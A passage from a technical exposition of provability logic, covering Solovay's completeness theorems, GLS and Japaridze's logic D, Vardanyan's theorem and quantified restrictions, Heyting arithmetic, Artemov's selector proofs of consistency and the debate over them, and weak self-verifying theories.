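Applying Solovay's construction to all unprovable formulas at once gives one such realization. Because GL is decidable, a program can list the formulas that GL does not prove, with a finite tree for each. Place all these trees side by side above a single world 0. The result is infinite, but once h leaves 0, it stays within one finite tree, so it still ends at some world. Let p* be the arithmetical sentence "h ends at a world where p is true", which now covers infinitely many worlds. If GL does not prove A, then A is false at the root r of some tree. As before, T ⊢ Sᵣ → ¬A* and T does not refute Sᵣ, so T does not prove A*.

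The sentences p₀*, p₁*, p₂*, … that this realization assigns to the letters are as independent as possible, in the sense that the only modal formulas T proves for them are those it proves for all sentences.

In 1993, V. Yu. Shavrukov determined which sets of modal formulas can arise as the formulas that PA proves under a single realization. Let X be a set of formulas in finitely many letters that an algorithm can list. Suppose also that X contains the theorems of GL in those letters and is closed under modus ponens and necessitation. Then some realization makes exactly the formulas in X provable in PA if and only if X is consistent and satisfies two conditions:

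- If □A is in X, then so is A.
- If □A ∨ □B is in X, then so is □A or □B.

Both conditions are necessary. If PA proves □A* ∨ □B*, then this Σ1 sentence is true, so PA proves A* or proves B*, and hence proves □A* or proves □B*. If PA proves □A*, it proves A* for the same reason.

The theorems of GL in finitely many letters satisfy both conditions. If GL proves neither A nor B, there is a tree with A false at its root and another with B false at its root. Adding a new root below both makes □A and □B false at the new root, so GL does not prove □A ∨ □B. The three-world tree for □p ∨ □¬p is the simplest case of this construction.

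## Solovay's second theorem and the limits of both results

GL contains the modal principles that T proves about its own provability, but it omits some true ones. The simplest is ¬□⊥, which becomes Con(T) under every realization. In 1976 Solovay also determined which modal formulas are true under every realization, whether or not T proves them.

Assume that all of T's theorems are true, as those of PA are. Then every realization of □A → A is true. GLS adds all these formulas to the theorems of GL. As we saw, its only rule is modus ponens, because necessitation would lead to a contradiction. Solovay's second theorem is that

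GLS ⊢ A if and only if A* is true for every realization *.

### Reducing GLS to GL

Let □B₁, …, □Bₖ be the subformulas of A that begin with □, and let R be the conjunction of the formulas □Bᵢ → Bᵢ. Then

GLS ⊢ A if and only if GL ⊢ R → A.

Only these k instances of reflection matter, so the decidability of GLS follows from that of GL. The definition of an always-true formula refers to arithmetical truth, so one would not expect decidability from it. De Almeida Borges and Joosten (2021) point out in *An Escape from Vardanyan's Theorem* that, given Tarski's theorem, there is no reason to expect these formulas to have even an arithmetical definition.

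One argument proves both the theorem and the reduction. If GL ⊢ R → A, then GLS ⊢ A, and if GLS ⊢ A, then A* is true under every interpretation *. It remains to find an interpretation that makes A* false when GL does not prove R → A. In that case there is a finite tree with R true and A false at its root, world 1. Solovay's construction adds a world 0 below the root and supplies sentences S₀, …, Sₙ. T proves that exactly one of them holds, and S₀ is the true one. This time, each letter has the same truth value at 0 as at 1, and p* is the disjunction of the Sᵢ for all worlds i, including 0, where p is true.

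For every subformula B of A, T then proves S₀ → B* if B is true at world 1, and S₀ → ¬B* if B is false there. The proof is by induction, as for the first theorem, and the argument for a false □C is the same with S₀ in place of Sᵢ. If □C is true at 1, then C is true at every world above 1, and also at 1 because R is true there. So T proves that each of S₀, …, Sₙ implies C*. Since T also proves S₀ ∨ … ∨ Sₙ, T ⊢ C*, and therefore T ⊢ □C*.

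Since A is false at 1, T ⊢ S₀ → ¬A*. Both S₀ and T's theorems are true, so A* is false.

As an example, let A be □(p → □p) → (□p ∨ □¬p), which means that T decides p if it proves that p implies its own provability. A countermodel needs □p and □¬p to be false at the root, so put two dead ends above it, with p true at one and false at the other. Boxed formulas are true at dead ends, so □(p → □p) is true at the root and A is false there. Now check the three conjuncts of R:

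| Conjunct of R | At the root |
|---|---|
| □p → p | true, because □p is false |
| □¬p → ¬p | true, because □¬p is false |
| □(p → □p) → (p → □p) | true only if p is false |

Making p false at the root completes the countermodel, so GLS does not prove A. The sentence S₃ that refuted □p ∨ □¬p is also an arithmetical counterexample to A. S₃ is Σ1, so T proves S₃ → □S₃, but T does not decide S₃. Like p at the root, S₃ is false. Every counterexample to A must be false, because GLS proves (p ∧ □(p → □p)) → □p. GL does not prove this formula.

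The test is simpler for a formula without letters. Its truth value is the same at all ranks from some point on, and GLS proves the formula exactly when that value is "true". GLS therefore proves or refutes every such formula. For instance, ¬□□⊥ is true at every rank from 2 upwards, so GLS proves it.

The difference between GL and GLS disappears if □A means "A is true and T proves A". Saitou and Noguchi have machine-checked that GL and GLS prove the same formulas under this reading, and that these formulas are the theorems of Grz, named after Andrzej Grzegorczyk. Grz contains □A → A and allows necessitation without contradiction.

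### When one theory reasons about another

The provability logic of T relative to a theory U is the set of modal formulas that U proves under every realization, where □ means provability in T. Solovay's two theorems determine this logic in two cases. When U is T itself and T is Σ1-sound, it is GL. When U consists of all true arithmetical sentences and T's theorems are true, it is GLS.

Other choices of U give logics in between. Let U be T + Con(T), with T Σ1-sound. U proves A* exactly when T proves Con(T) → A*, so by Solovay's first theorem the logic contains exactly those A for which GL ⊢ ¬□⊥ → A. Now let U be T plus reflection for every Σ1 sentence. Since □A ∨ □B is equivalent to a Σ1 sentence, U proves

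□(□A ∨ □B) → (□A ∨ □B).

Giorgi Japaridze's logic D adds this principle and ¬□⊥ to GL, with modus ponens but not necessitation. D is the provability logic of T relative to this U. It does not contain all of GLS because U lacks reflection for more complex sentences.

The classification of all these logics uses the formulas Fₙ, where Fₙ is □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥ and □ⁿ stands for n boxes. Fₙ is false at worlds of rank n and true at all others. The trace of a logic is the set of numbers n such that some theorem of the logic is false at the root of a finite model whose root has rank n. Artemov (1985), in *On modal logics axiomatizing provability*, used the trace to classify provability logics, and Lev Beklemishev completed the classification. Every provability logic of one theory relative to another has one of these forms:

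- GL plus Fₙ for every n in some set of numbers
- GL plus the statement that at least one of a finite list of Fₙ is false
- the theorems that a logic of the second form has in common with D
- the theorems that a logic of the second form has in common with GLS

The first form gives GL when its set is empty. If the list in the second form is empty, the added statement is a contradiction and the logic contains every formula, so the last two forms include D and GLS. Most modal logics do not describe provability in this sense. Artemov proved that between the least and the greatest of the arithmetically complete logics there are as many others as there are real numbers. No provability logic lies strictly between D and GLS.

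If U is the set of all true sentences, the logic depends only on how far T can be trusted:

| Theory T | True modal principles of provability in T |
|---|---|
| All theorems are true | GLS |
| Σ1-sound, but some theorem is false | D |
| Not Σ1-sound, but proves no □ⁿ⊥ | GL plus every Fₙ |
| Proves □ⁿ⊥, with n as small as possible | GL plus ¬Fₙ |

The theory PA + ¬Con(PA) belongs in the last row, with n = 1. It is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, so ¬□⊥ and □□⊥ are both true of it. Their conjunction is equivalent to ¬F₁.

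Saitou and Noguchi's Lean development also contains Solovay's second theorem, the general classification and the table's special case. For the classification, they wrote the formal statements and chose the strategy, then delegated the proofs to Anthropic's model Claude. This took about three weeks, including reorganising their provability-logic code. They have not yet checked that D is the logic of T relative to T plus Σ1 reflection. The proof needs arithmetical definitions of truth for sentences of limited complexity, which their development lacks.

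### Vardanyan's theorem

A propositional formula cannot express the difference between "T proves every instance of A(x)" and "T proves ∀xA(x)". Expressing it requires adding quantifiers and predicate letters to the modal language. A realization then assigns to each predicate letter an arithmetical formula with the right number of free variables, and □A(x) becomes □A(ẋ), with the numeral of x in place of the variable.

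T proves every realization of □∀xA(x) → ∀x□A(x), but not every realization of the converse. Let A(x) be "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1". T proves ∀x□A(ẋ), because either no x codes such a proof and T proves A(ẋ) for each x, or T is inconsistent and proves everything. But □∀xA(x) is □Con(T), which implies □⊥ by the formalized second incompleteness theorem. If T proved the converse for this A, it would therefore prove □⊥, which no Σ1-sound T does.

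For a time, logicians believed that GL and predicate logic, together with principles like the valid one, would prove every always provable formula. According to de Almeida Borges and Joosten, Franco Montagna then found one that this system does not prove. Soon afterwards, Artemov showed that no arithmetical formula defines the set of quantified formulas that are true under every realization.

Artemov's idea is to write arithmetic itself in the modal language. Replace equality, successor, addition and multiplication with predicate letters, and let Ax be a finite list of arithmetical axioms in these letters. Let Dec state that every instance of each letter is provable or refutable, for example ∀x∀y(□E(x, y) ∨ □¬E(x, y)) for the letter E that replaces equality. If a realization makes Dec true, its relations are decidable, because a program can search for a proof or a refutation of each instance.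 By a theorem of Stanley Tennenbaum, a structure with decidable relations that satisfies enough arithmetic must be a copy of the ordinary numbers. For any arithmetical sentence S, let S′ be its translation into the letters. Then

(Ax ∧ Dec) → S′ is true under every realization if and only if S is true.

An arithmetical definition of the always-true formulas would therefore define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

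Valery Vardanyan and Vann McGee independently found the corresponding result for the quantified formulas that PA proves under every realization. The set of these formulas is Π2 because its definition has the form "for every realization there is a proof". Vardanyan and McGee showed that it is Π2-complete, meaning that every Π2 set reduces to it. Any set that a program can list is Σ1, and no Π2-complete set is Σ1, so no program can list these formulas and no axiom system can generate exactly this set. The set of propositional formulas that PA proves under every realization has a definition of the same form, but Solovay's theorem shows that it is decidable.

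Vardanyan later proved that one predicate letter with one argument is enough for this result, even if no □ occurs inside another. Alessandro Berarducci showed that it still holds if realizations may use only Σ1 formulas. Albert Visser and Maartje de Jonge extended it to most other theories in *No Escape from Vardanyan's Theorem*.

### Restricting the language

De Almeida Borges and Joosten escaped by removing negation and implication. Their calculus QRC₁, from *Quantified Reflection Calculus with one modality* (2020), has formulas built from ⊤ and predicate letters with ∧, ∀ and ◇ only. It derives statements φ ⊢ ψ, where φ and ψ are such formulas. Besides the usual rules for ∧ and ∀, it has

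- ◇◇φ ⊢ ◇φ
- if φ ⊢ ψ, then ◇φ ⊢ ◇ψ

In 2021 they proved that φ ⊢ ψ is derivable exactly when PA proves the implication from φ to ψ under every realization. The calculus is decidable, unlike the full logic, and Nedeljković (2026) showed in *A Sequent Calculus for the Quantified Reflection Calculus QRC1* that its decision problem is NP-complete. His sequent calculus discards all side formulas whenever a proof passes through a ◇, which keeps proofs short enough for the NP bound.

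The restriction blocks Artemov's argument because the language cannot express Ax or Dec, which need negation and disjunction. But it also excludes most of what distinguishes provability from other modal notions. Löb's axiom, written with ◇, is ◇φ → ◇(φ ∧ ¬◇φ), which needs negation. De Almeida Borges and Joosten found that QRC₁ contains the restricted statements provable in any logic between quantified K4, which lacks Löb's axiom, and quantified GL. Even adding the invalid principle ∀x□A → □∀xA to quantified K4 does not change which restricted statements are provable.

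Other restrictions also work. Artemov and Japaridze proved that the principles with only one variable are decidable. Rostislav Yavorsky found a complete logic for a language in which □ binds every free variable of the formula after it, so □A(x) means □∀xA(x).

### Constructive arithmetic

Heyting arithmetic (HA) has the same axioms as PA but uses intuitionistic logic, which lacks the law A ∨ ¬A. Its provability logic contains iGL, the intuitionistic version of GL, as well as principles that fail for PA.

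If HA proves A ∨ B, then it proves A or it proves B. One might therefore expect □(A ∨ B) → (□A ∨ □B) to be a principle of its provability logic, but John Myhill and Harvey Friedman showed that HA does not prove this about itself. Daniel Leivant found a weaker version that it does prove:

□(A ∨ B) → □(A ∨ □B).

PA does not prove Leivant's principle. Let B be the Gödel sentence G and let A be ¬G. PA proves ¬G ∨ G, so if it proved the principle, it would also prove ¬G ∨ □G. But G implies ¬□G, so PA would then refute G, which it does not.

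Markov's rule gives another principle, □¬¬□A → □□A, because HA proves a Σ1 sentence S whenever it proves ¬¬S. De Almeida Borges and Joosten (2023) explain the general pattern in *Strictly Positive Fragments of the Provability Logic of Heyting Arithmetic*. A rule from A to B is admissible for HA if every substitution that makes A provable also makes B provable. Visser showed that HA has the same admissible rules as intuitionistic propositional logic and that each one gives a principle □A → □B.

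Finding a complete list took about fifty years. In *The Σ1 Provability Logic of HA* (2014), Mohammad Ardeshir and Mojtaba Mojtahedi solved the case in which letters stand only for Σ1 sentences. Mojtahedi (2022), in *On Provability Logic of HA*, reduced the general problem to this case. His axioms are those of iGL plus □A → □B for every pair A, B that meets the following condition:

for every E in a certain class, if iGL ⊢ E → A, then iGL ⊢ E → B.

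The definition of the class is technical, but an algorithm can check the condition, so the logic is decidable. According to Saitou and Noguchi, Mojtahedi's paper was still under review in September 2026, and they hope to settle the matter by checking the proof in Lean. Rosalie Iemhoff's earlier conjecture, about a richer language with a binary operator, remains open.

An analogue of Solovay's second theorem holds for HA when letters stand for Σ1 sentences. *Hard Provability Logics* (2019) shows that the true principles then need only □A → A as an additional axiom. De Almeida Borges and Joosten proved in 2023 that HA and PA have exactly the same principles in the language of QRC₁.

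### Logics of non-standard predicates

GL describes the standard Prov. Other provability predicates, such as Rosser predicates, may violate D2 or D3 and so have other logics. Kurahashi proved that the principles that hold for every provability predicate form the logic N. N has only the propositional tautologies, modus ponens and necessitation, so D1 is the only law of provability that all these predicates share. Adding the rule "from ¬A, infer ¬□A" to N gives NR, the logic of the principles common to all Rosser predicates.

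A single predicate can have a stronger logic. For example, some Σ1 predicate has exactly the logic K, which adds D2 to N, and some Rosser predicate has exactly KD, which is K plus ¬□⊥. Kogure and Kurahashi studied predicates for which D2 may fail but HB1 holds, so that □A → □B is provable whenever A → B is. The basic logic of such predicates is MN, which adds this rule to N. They constructed a predicate for each of five logics:

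| Logic | Axioms added to MN | Type of predicate |
|---|---|---|
| MN | none | Σ1 |
| MN4 | □A → □□A | Σ1 |
| MNP | ¬□⊥ | Rosser |
| MNP4 | ¬□⊥ and □A → □□A | Rosser |
| MND | ¬(□A ∧ □¬A) | Rosser |

Ordinary Kripke models do not work for these logics because they make D2 valid. Kogure and Kurahashi instead let each world have access to non-empty sets of worlds, and □A is true at a world exactly when each of these sets contains a world where A is true. If a set is accessible, so is every set that contains it. Suppose the smallest set accessible from x is {y, z}, with p true at y and false at z. Then □p and □¬p are both true at x, but □⊥ is false. So ¬□⊥ does not imply ¬(□p ∧ □¬p) in MNP. This is the modal counterpart of the difference between Löb's version of consistency and the schematic one.

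The table has no row for MND plus □A → □□A. A predicate with that logic would satisfy HB1 and D3, and T would prove its schematic consistency statement. The second incompleteness theorem for predicates satisfying HB1 and D3 rules this out.

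## What a consistent theory can and cannot prove about itself

The following table gives results for a Σ1-sound T, such as PA. T + A is consistent exactly when T does not refute A, so "T + Con(T) is consistent" is written ¬□□⊥.

| Claim | In symbols | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| T is consistent | ¬□⊥ | True but unprovable | The second incompleteness theorem |
| T is inconsistent | □⊥ | False and unprovable | T proves no false Σ1 sentence |
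| If T is consistent, T does not prove that it is | ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥ | Provable | The formalized second theorem |
| If T is consistent, so is T + Con(T) | ¬□⊥ → ¬□□⊥ | True but unprovable | It is equivalent to reflection for □⊥, which T does not prove |
| T does not prove A | ¬□A | Unprovable for every A, and true if A is not a theorem | □⊥ implies □A, so ¬□A implies Con(T) |
| If T proves A, then A | □A → A | Provable if A is a theorem, otherwise true but unprovable | Löb's theorem |
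| If T proves A, it proves that it does | □A → □□A | Provable | D3 |
| If T proves that it proves A, it proves A | □□A → □A | Provable if A is a theorem, otherwise true but unprovable | It is reflection for □A, and T proves □A only if it proves A |
| If T proves that it proves A or proves B, it proves one of them | □(□A ∨ □B) → (□A ∨ □B) | Provable if A or B is a theorem, otherwise true but unprovable | It is reflection for □A ∨ □B, which is equivalent to a Σ1 sentence |

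T cannot prove that a sentence is not a theorem of T, even when the sentence is 1 + 1 = 3. It can prove such claims only on the assumption that T is consistent, and even that assumption is too weak for some sentences, such as ¬Con(T).

### Deciding claims without letters

Some of these claims, such as ¬□⊥ → ¬□□⊥, contain no sentence letters. In 1975 Harvey Friedman asked whether an algorithm could decide which claims of this kind are true, and George Boolos soon showed that one can. The method rewrites each claim using only logical connectives and the sentences ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on.

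The procedure relies on the fact that the truth value of a formula C without letters depends only on the rank of the world. If C is true at every rank, □C is equivalent to ⊤. Otherwise, let m be the lowest rank at which C is false. Then □C and □ᵐ⁺¹⊥ are both true at exactly the ranks from 0 to m, so the procedure replaces □C with □ᵐ⁺¹⊥. It starts with the innermost boxes and works outwards.

The resulting combination gives both verdicts:

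- T proves the claim if and only if it is true at every rank. If it is false at rank m, it implies □ᵐ⁺¹⊥ → □ᵐ⊥, since rank m is the only one where that formula is false. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove □ᵐ⊥, which no Σ1-sound theory does.
- The claim is true if and only if it is true at all sufficiently high ranks, because there, as in reality, all the formulas □⊥, □□⊥ and so on that occur in it are false.

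Take the claim that a consistent T does not prove "if T is consistent, so is T + Con(T)". In symbols it is

¬□⊥ → ¬□(¬□⊥ → ¬□□⊥).

The formula in parentheses is false only at rank 1, so putting a box in front of it gives a formula equivalent to □□⊥. The whole claim then reduces to ¬□⊥ → ¬□□⊥, which is false at rank 1 and true elsewhere. So T can prove the second incompleteness theorem about itself, but it cannot prove this very similar claim about its limitations, even though the claim is true.

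### PA + ¬Con(PA)

The theory U = PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent but not Σ1-sound, and several results differ from those for Σ1-sound theories. U proves □⊥, where □ means provability in U, and therefore proves □A for every A. So U proves a letterless sentence exactly when the sentence is true at rank 0. Since U is consistent and proves □⊥, both ¬□⊥ and □□⊥ are true, so a letterless sentence is true exactly when it is true at rank 1.

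| Claim | In U | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| U is consistent | Refuted | True |
| U is inconsistent | Proved | False |
| If U is consistent, so is U + Con(U) | Proved | False |
| U does not prove A | Refuted for every A | True if A is not a theorem |
| □□A → □A | Proved for every A | False if A is not a theorem |
| □(□A ∨ □B) → (□A ∨ □B) | Proved for all A and B | False if neither is a theorem |

Löb's theorem still holds, so U proves □A → A only when it proves A. But if A is ¬Con(U), U proves □A → A even though this implication is false: □A is true because U proves A, while A itself is false. The formalized second theorem and D3 are provable and true, as before.

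PA proves that if PA is consistent, then so is U, which is PA + ¬Con(PA). This is the formalized second theorem, because U is consistent exactly when PA does not prove Con(PA). Anyone who believes that PA is consistent should therefore believe that U is too. But one of U's axioms, ¬Con(PA), is false, so consistency alone is a poor reason to believe what a theory proves.

### What PA proves about other theories

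PA proves the consistency of many weaker theories, including all its own finite parts. Andrzej Mostowski proved in 1952 that PA ⊢ Con(F) for every finite set F of axioms of PA. Tarski's theorem rules out a formula that defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, but for each n there is a formula Trₙ that defines truth for formulas with at most n alternating blocks of quantifiers. If A is such a formula, PA proves that A is equivalent to Trₙ(A). Choose n large enough for all the axioms in F. Then PA can argue as follows:

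1. Suppose there is a proof of 0 = 1 from F. By cut elimination, which PA can prove, there is also a proof that contains only parts of the axioms in F and of 0 = 1. Every formula in it is simple enough for Trₙ.
2. The axioms in F satisfy Trₙ, because PA proves each of them.
3. The rules of inference preserve Trₙ, so by induction every line of the proof satisfies it.
4. But 0 = 1 does not.

The number n depends on F, so this gives a separate proof for each F. PA does not prove the single statement "for every F, Con(F)", because any proof of a contradiction uses only finitely many axioms, and so the statement implies Con(PA). PA does prove "for every F, PA proves Con(F)", because one can formalize the whole argument in PA. Mostowski's theorem also implies that no finite set of axioms is enough for PA. If some F had all of PA's theorems, F would prove its own consistency, contradicting the second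 incompleteness theorem.

Proving Con(PA) requires a theory that goes beyond PA, such as PA + Con(PA) or the set theory ZF, and proving that theory's consistency requires a further theory. Löb's theorem rules out two ways of avoiding this regress, provided that PA can verify the arrangement: two theories that prove each other's consistency, and an endless sequence in which each theory proves the consistency of the next. Let a program list theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … that extend PA, and suppose PA proves that each of them proves the consistency of the next. Let X be the sentence "every Tₙ is inconsistent".

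1. Work in PA and suppose that PA proves X.
2. Each Tₙ extends PA, so it also proves X, and hence proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. But Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁) as well, so Tₙ is inconsistent. Since this holds for every n, X follows.
4. So PA ⊢ □X → X, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ X.
5. T₀ therefore proves both Con(T₁) and its negation.

If S and T prove each other's consistency, PA can check the two proofs, so the sequence S, T, S, T, … satisfies the condition and both theories are inconsistent. The constant sequence T, T, T, … gives the second incompleteness theorem for T.

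This result can fail if PA cannot prove that each theory proves the consistency of the next, although it is often stated for all computable sequences. Let C(0) be 0 = 0, let C(x + 1) be the statement that PA + C(x) is consistent, and let S be PA + ∀xC(x). S is true and hence consistent, so S + ¬Con(S) is consistent too. Now let Tₙ be PA plus the sentence "the smallest S-proof of 0 = 1 has a code a with a ≥ n, and C(a − n) holds". All these sentences follow from S + ¬Con(S), so every Tₙ is consistent. No ordinary number codes an S-proof of 0 = 1, and PA proves this for each number separately, so Tₙ proves that a > n. It follows in Tₙ that PA + C(a − n − 1) is consistent, and so is Tₙ₊₁. The number a is infinite in any model of these theories, so a − n never reaches 0 at an ordinary n. PA cannot prove that it never does, because if S were inconsistent, a would be an ordinary number.

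### Consistency as a schema

For each number n, PA proves the sentence "n̄ does not code a proof of 0 = 1". In papers since 2019, Artemov has argued that this infinite list of sentences, called the consistency schema, expresses the consistency of PA better than the single sentence Con(PA) does. He also argues that PA can prove the schema in a uniform way.

He traces the idea to Hilbert, who wanted a consistency proof to consist of a method for transforming derivations and a proof that the method always succeeds. Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, explains how this was meant to work. Hilbert replaced quantifiers with terms of the form εₓA(x), which stands for the smallest number with the property A, if there is one. Suppose a derivation of 0 ≠ 0 contains just one such term, for a property A that one can check by calculation:

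1. Replace the term everywhere with 0. All the axioms in the derivation become true statements about particular numbers, except perhaps those of the form A(t) → A(εₓA(x)), which become A(t) → A(0).
2. If one of these is false, A(t) is true. Let k be the value of t, and search the numbers up to k for the smallest n that has the property A.
3. Replace the term with n instead. Now all the axioms are true, so the derivation cannot end in 0 ≠ 0.

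When a derivation contains many such terms, some nested inside others, one has to repeat the replacements and prove that the process ends.

Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, generalises this two-part form. A selector proof of the sentences F(0), F(1), F(2), … in PA consists of a primitive recursive function s, the selector, and a proof in PA that

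for every x, s(x) codes a PA-proof of F(ẋ).

For the consistency schema, the selector takes a derivation D and finds an n large enough for all the formulas in D. It constructs a PA-proof that every line of D satisfies Trₙ and that 0 = 1 does not, so 0 = 1 is not a line of D. Because n may depend on D, the argument does not need cut elimination. PA can prove that this procedure works for every D.

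Selector proofs add no theorems to PA. If PA proves that s(n) codes a proof of F(n̄), then it also proves F(n̄), since PA proves each numerical case of reflection. One of Artemov's examples from ordinary mathematics is complete induction, which textbooks prove by showing how to derive each instance from the usual induction axioms. PA has no single sentence that covers all the instances. Artemov argues that if such proofs count as proofs in PA, then so should the selector proof of consistency.

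The second incompleteness theorem excludes some selector proofs. Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, calls a selector proof compact if PA can verify that the proofs s(0), s(1), s(2), … all use only axioms from one finite set. PA proves that every instance of F(x) provable from a given finite set of its axioms is true, so a compact selector proof yields a PA-proof of ∀xF(x). For the consistency schema, this would be a proof of Con(PA), so that schema has no compact selector proof. Artemov's own selector uses more and more induction axioms as the derivations become more complex.

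*Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) extends the method to ZF and to all extensions of PA or ZF that keep the same language and have axioms an algorithm can recognise. Given a derivation, Grobner's selector collects the finitely many axioms it uses, constructs a proof in the theory that those axioms are consistent, and uses that proof to prove that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. This works because Mostowski's theorem holds for all these theories and an algorithm can produce the required consistency proofs.

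### How much a selector proof shows

Nobody disputes the mathematics. The disagreement is over whether PA has thereby proved its own consistency.

Artemov's *Provability of Consistency* (2019) quotes an early objection that Timothy Chow raised on a mailing list. If proving every instance is enough, any proof of Goldbach's conjecture, by whatever means, would make the conjecture provable by elementary means, because each instance is a short calculation. Requiring PA to verify the selector answers this objection, since PA cannot verify a selector for every true schema.

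Exactly when it can is known for properties that a finite calculation settles. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, shows that T has a selector proof of the instances of such a property F if and only if

T ⊢ Con(T) → ∀xF(x).

For one direction, suppose T proves this implication, and work in T. If F(x) holds, the calculation is a proof of F(ẋ). If F(x) fails, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including F(ẋ). For the other direction, suppose that F(ẋ) is provable for every x and that T is consistent. If F(x) failed for some x, ¬F(ẋ) would also be provable, contradicting the consistency of T.

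For another theory W, PA has a selector proof of W's consistency exactly when PA ⊢ Con(PA) → Con(W). So, by the first table, PA has a selector proof of the consistency of PA + ¬Con(PA) but not of PA + Con(PA). Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire had independently noticed in 2019 that there is none for PA + Con(PA). If W is PA itself, the implication is the tautology Con(PA) → Con(PA), so PA has a selector proof of its own consistency. Gadsby takes no position on whether a selector proof establishes consistency, but his theorem implies that every theory of this kind, even an inconsistent one, has a selector proof of its own consistency.

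Heck had made a similar point in an April 2019 message, which Artemov answers in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019). IΣ1 proves that PA + 0 = 1 proves, for each n, that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 from its axioms. Artemov replied that this was not his proposal. He rejects selectors that handle an actual proof of 0 = 1 by deriving whatever they need from the contradiction, and he requires the selector to come from a genuine informal proof that the derivation contains no contradiction. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), Artemov points out that defenders of Con(PA) also rely on informal judgement when they reject Rosser's consistency statement as contrived.

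This reply is fair, but it does not restore the value of the formal part. Artemov's own selector also works for PA + 0 = 1. Given a derivation D in that theory, it builds a proof that derives every line of D, infers that the lines satisfy Trₙ, and concludes that 0 = 1 is not among them. PA verifies that the selector always produces such a proof, both for PA + 0 = 1 and for PA itself. The informal assumption that the axioms are true fails for PA + 0 = 1. Artemov accepts that the informal proof is indispensable and gives the formalization the smaller role of certifying that the proof uses no axioms from outside the theory.

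Another objection is that the selector proof does not prove the single sentence Con(PA). It shows that for every x there is a proof that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1. From this, PA can conclude that any particular number does not code such a proof, but it cannot conclude this for all x at once. Artemov replies that it does not need to, because Con(PA) is a stronger claim than the consistency of PA. In a non-standard model, the quantifier in Con(PA) also covers infinite elements, which code no actual derivations.

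This reply is too broad, because it applies to every general statement of arithmetic. Goldbach's conjecture also covers infinite elements in non-standard models, yet nobody concludes that the usual formula for it is too strong. In the standard model, Con(PA) is true exactly when no derivation in PA ends in 0 = 1. *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (Artemov 2025) has a further difficulty. To compare the two notions inside PA, it formalizes "every sentence of the schema is true", and the result is provably equivalent to Con(PA). The schema is weaker than Con(PA) in the sense that PA already proves all its sentences, so adding them to PA makes nothing new provable.

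Both sides appeal to Hilbert's programme. Artemov holds that selector proofs vindicate an important part of it, because a theory can verify its own derivations without new axioms. He grants that Hilbert's hope of proving strong theories consistent in weaker ones, such as ZF in PA, remains out of reach. On Zach's account, however, Hilbert wanted to justify infinitary mathematics by finitary means, so the proof that the method for transforming derivations always works must also be finitary, yet it may need infinitary reasoning. A selector proof that uses induction for formulas of unlimited complexity does not help someone who doubts whether such induction is consistent.

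Grobner takes a more modest position and does not think that selector proofs challenge the second incompleteness theorem. He places them between proving each instance separately and proving Con(T), and he holds that the theorem excludes only the proof of Con(T). A selector proof is a uniform way of producing proofs, and it gives no new reason to believe that the theory is consistent.

### Theories that do prove their consistency statement

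Some weak theories prove their own consistency, stated in the usual form, without a special provability predicate or a schema. The second incompleteness theorem does not apply to them because they lack some of the arithmetic its proof requires.

Dan Willard constructed such theories from the 1990s onwards. Their language has symbols for subtraction and division instead of addition and multiplication. Division can be used to express x × y = z, but the theories do not prove that every two numbers have a product. The usual argument for D2 joins two proofs, which involves multiplying codes. If a theory cannot prove that products always exist, it cannot prove in this way that the joined proof has a code, so the usual arguments for D2 and D3 fail.

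Willard adds an axiom that, by a fixed-point construction, states the consistency of the whole theory, including that axiom. Proving the consistency statement is then trivial, and the hard part is to show that the theory with the new axiom is in fact consistent. How much arithmetic it can contain depends on the kind of proof that the axiom is about:

| Consistency statement for | What the theory must not prove |
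|---|---|
| Cut-free proofs, which use no lemmas | That every two numbers have a product |
| Ordinary proofs | That every two numbers have a product, or that they have a sum |

Pakhomov's 2019 paper *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* describes a more natural example. The theory is about finite sets, and its numbers are sets of a particular kind. Its infinitely many axioms together guarantee that each individual hereditarily finite set exists, but any finite number of them hold in some finite structure. Since a proof uses only finitely many axioms, the theory cannot prove that every number has a successor, although it proves this for 0, for 1, and so on.

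Pakhomov's theory proves its own consistency statement for ordinary proofs, without taking that statement as an axiom. Pavel Pudlák's stronger form of the second incompleteness theorem covers every consistent theory that can interpret Robinson's Q. Pakhomov's theory cannot interpret Q, because Q has only infinite models and every finite part of Pakhomov's theory has a finite model.

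## Many provability operators and the logic GLP

GL can express that T is consistent (¬□⊥), that T + Con(T) is consistent (¬□□⊥), and so on. The Σ1-soundness of T implies all of these sentences. A letterless formula of GL that implied them all would be false at every rank, so GL would refute it. To express properties as strong as Σ1-soundness, logicians add stronger provability operators.

A Πn sentence has n alternating blocks of quantifiers, starting with "for all", in front of a formula with only bounded quantifiers. For example, Con(T) is Π1. A Σn sentence starts with "there is" instead. Let [n]A mean that T proves A when all true Πn sentences are added as axioms, and let ⟨n⟩A be ¬[n]¬A. The operator [0] is the ordinary □, because T already proves every true sentence with only bounded quantifiers. The operator [1] is stronger. If T is consistent, Con(T) is a true Π1 sentence, so [1]Con(T)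 is true, but [0]Con(T) is false.

⟨1⟩⊤ states that T is consistent with all true Π1 sentences. This is Σ1-soundness, since T is inconsistent with a true Π1 sentence exactly when it proves that sentence's negation, a false Σ1 sentence. In general, ⟨n⟩⊤ states that all Σn theorems of T are true. No algorithm can list what T proves from all true Π1 sentences, but the partial truth definitions from Mostowski's argument still let us define this kind of provability in T. [n]A becomes the Σn+1 sentence "for some true Πn sentence π, T proves π → A".

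Another reading of [n] uses the ω-rule, which infers ∀xA(x) from the infinitely many premises A(0), A(1), A(2), … Here [n]A means that A has a proof in which uses of the rule are nested at most n deep. One use of the rule is enough to prove Con(T), because T proves for each number that it does not code a proof of 0 = 1. One use is also enough to prove any true Π2 sentence ∀x∃yφ(x, y), because T proves each instance ∃yφ(n̄, y), which is a true Σ1 sentence. So [1] is stronger on this reading than on the other, but both readings satisfy the same modal laws.

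### The axioms of GLP

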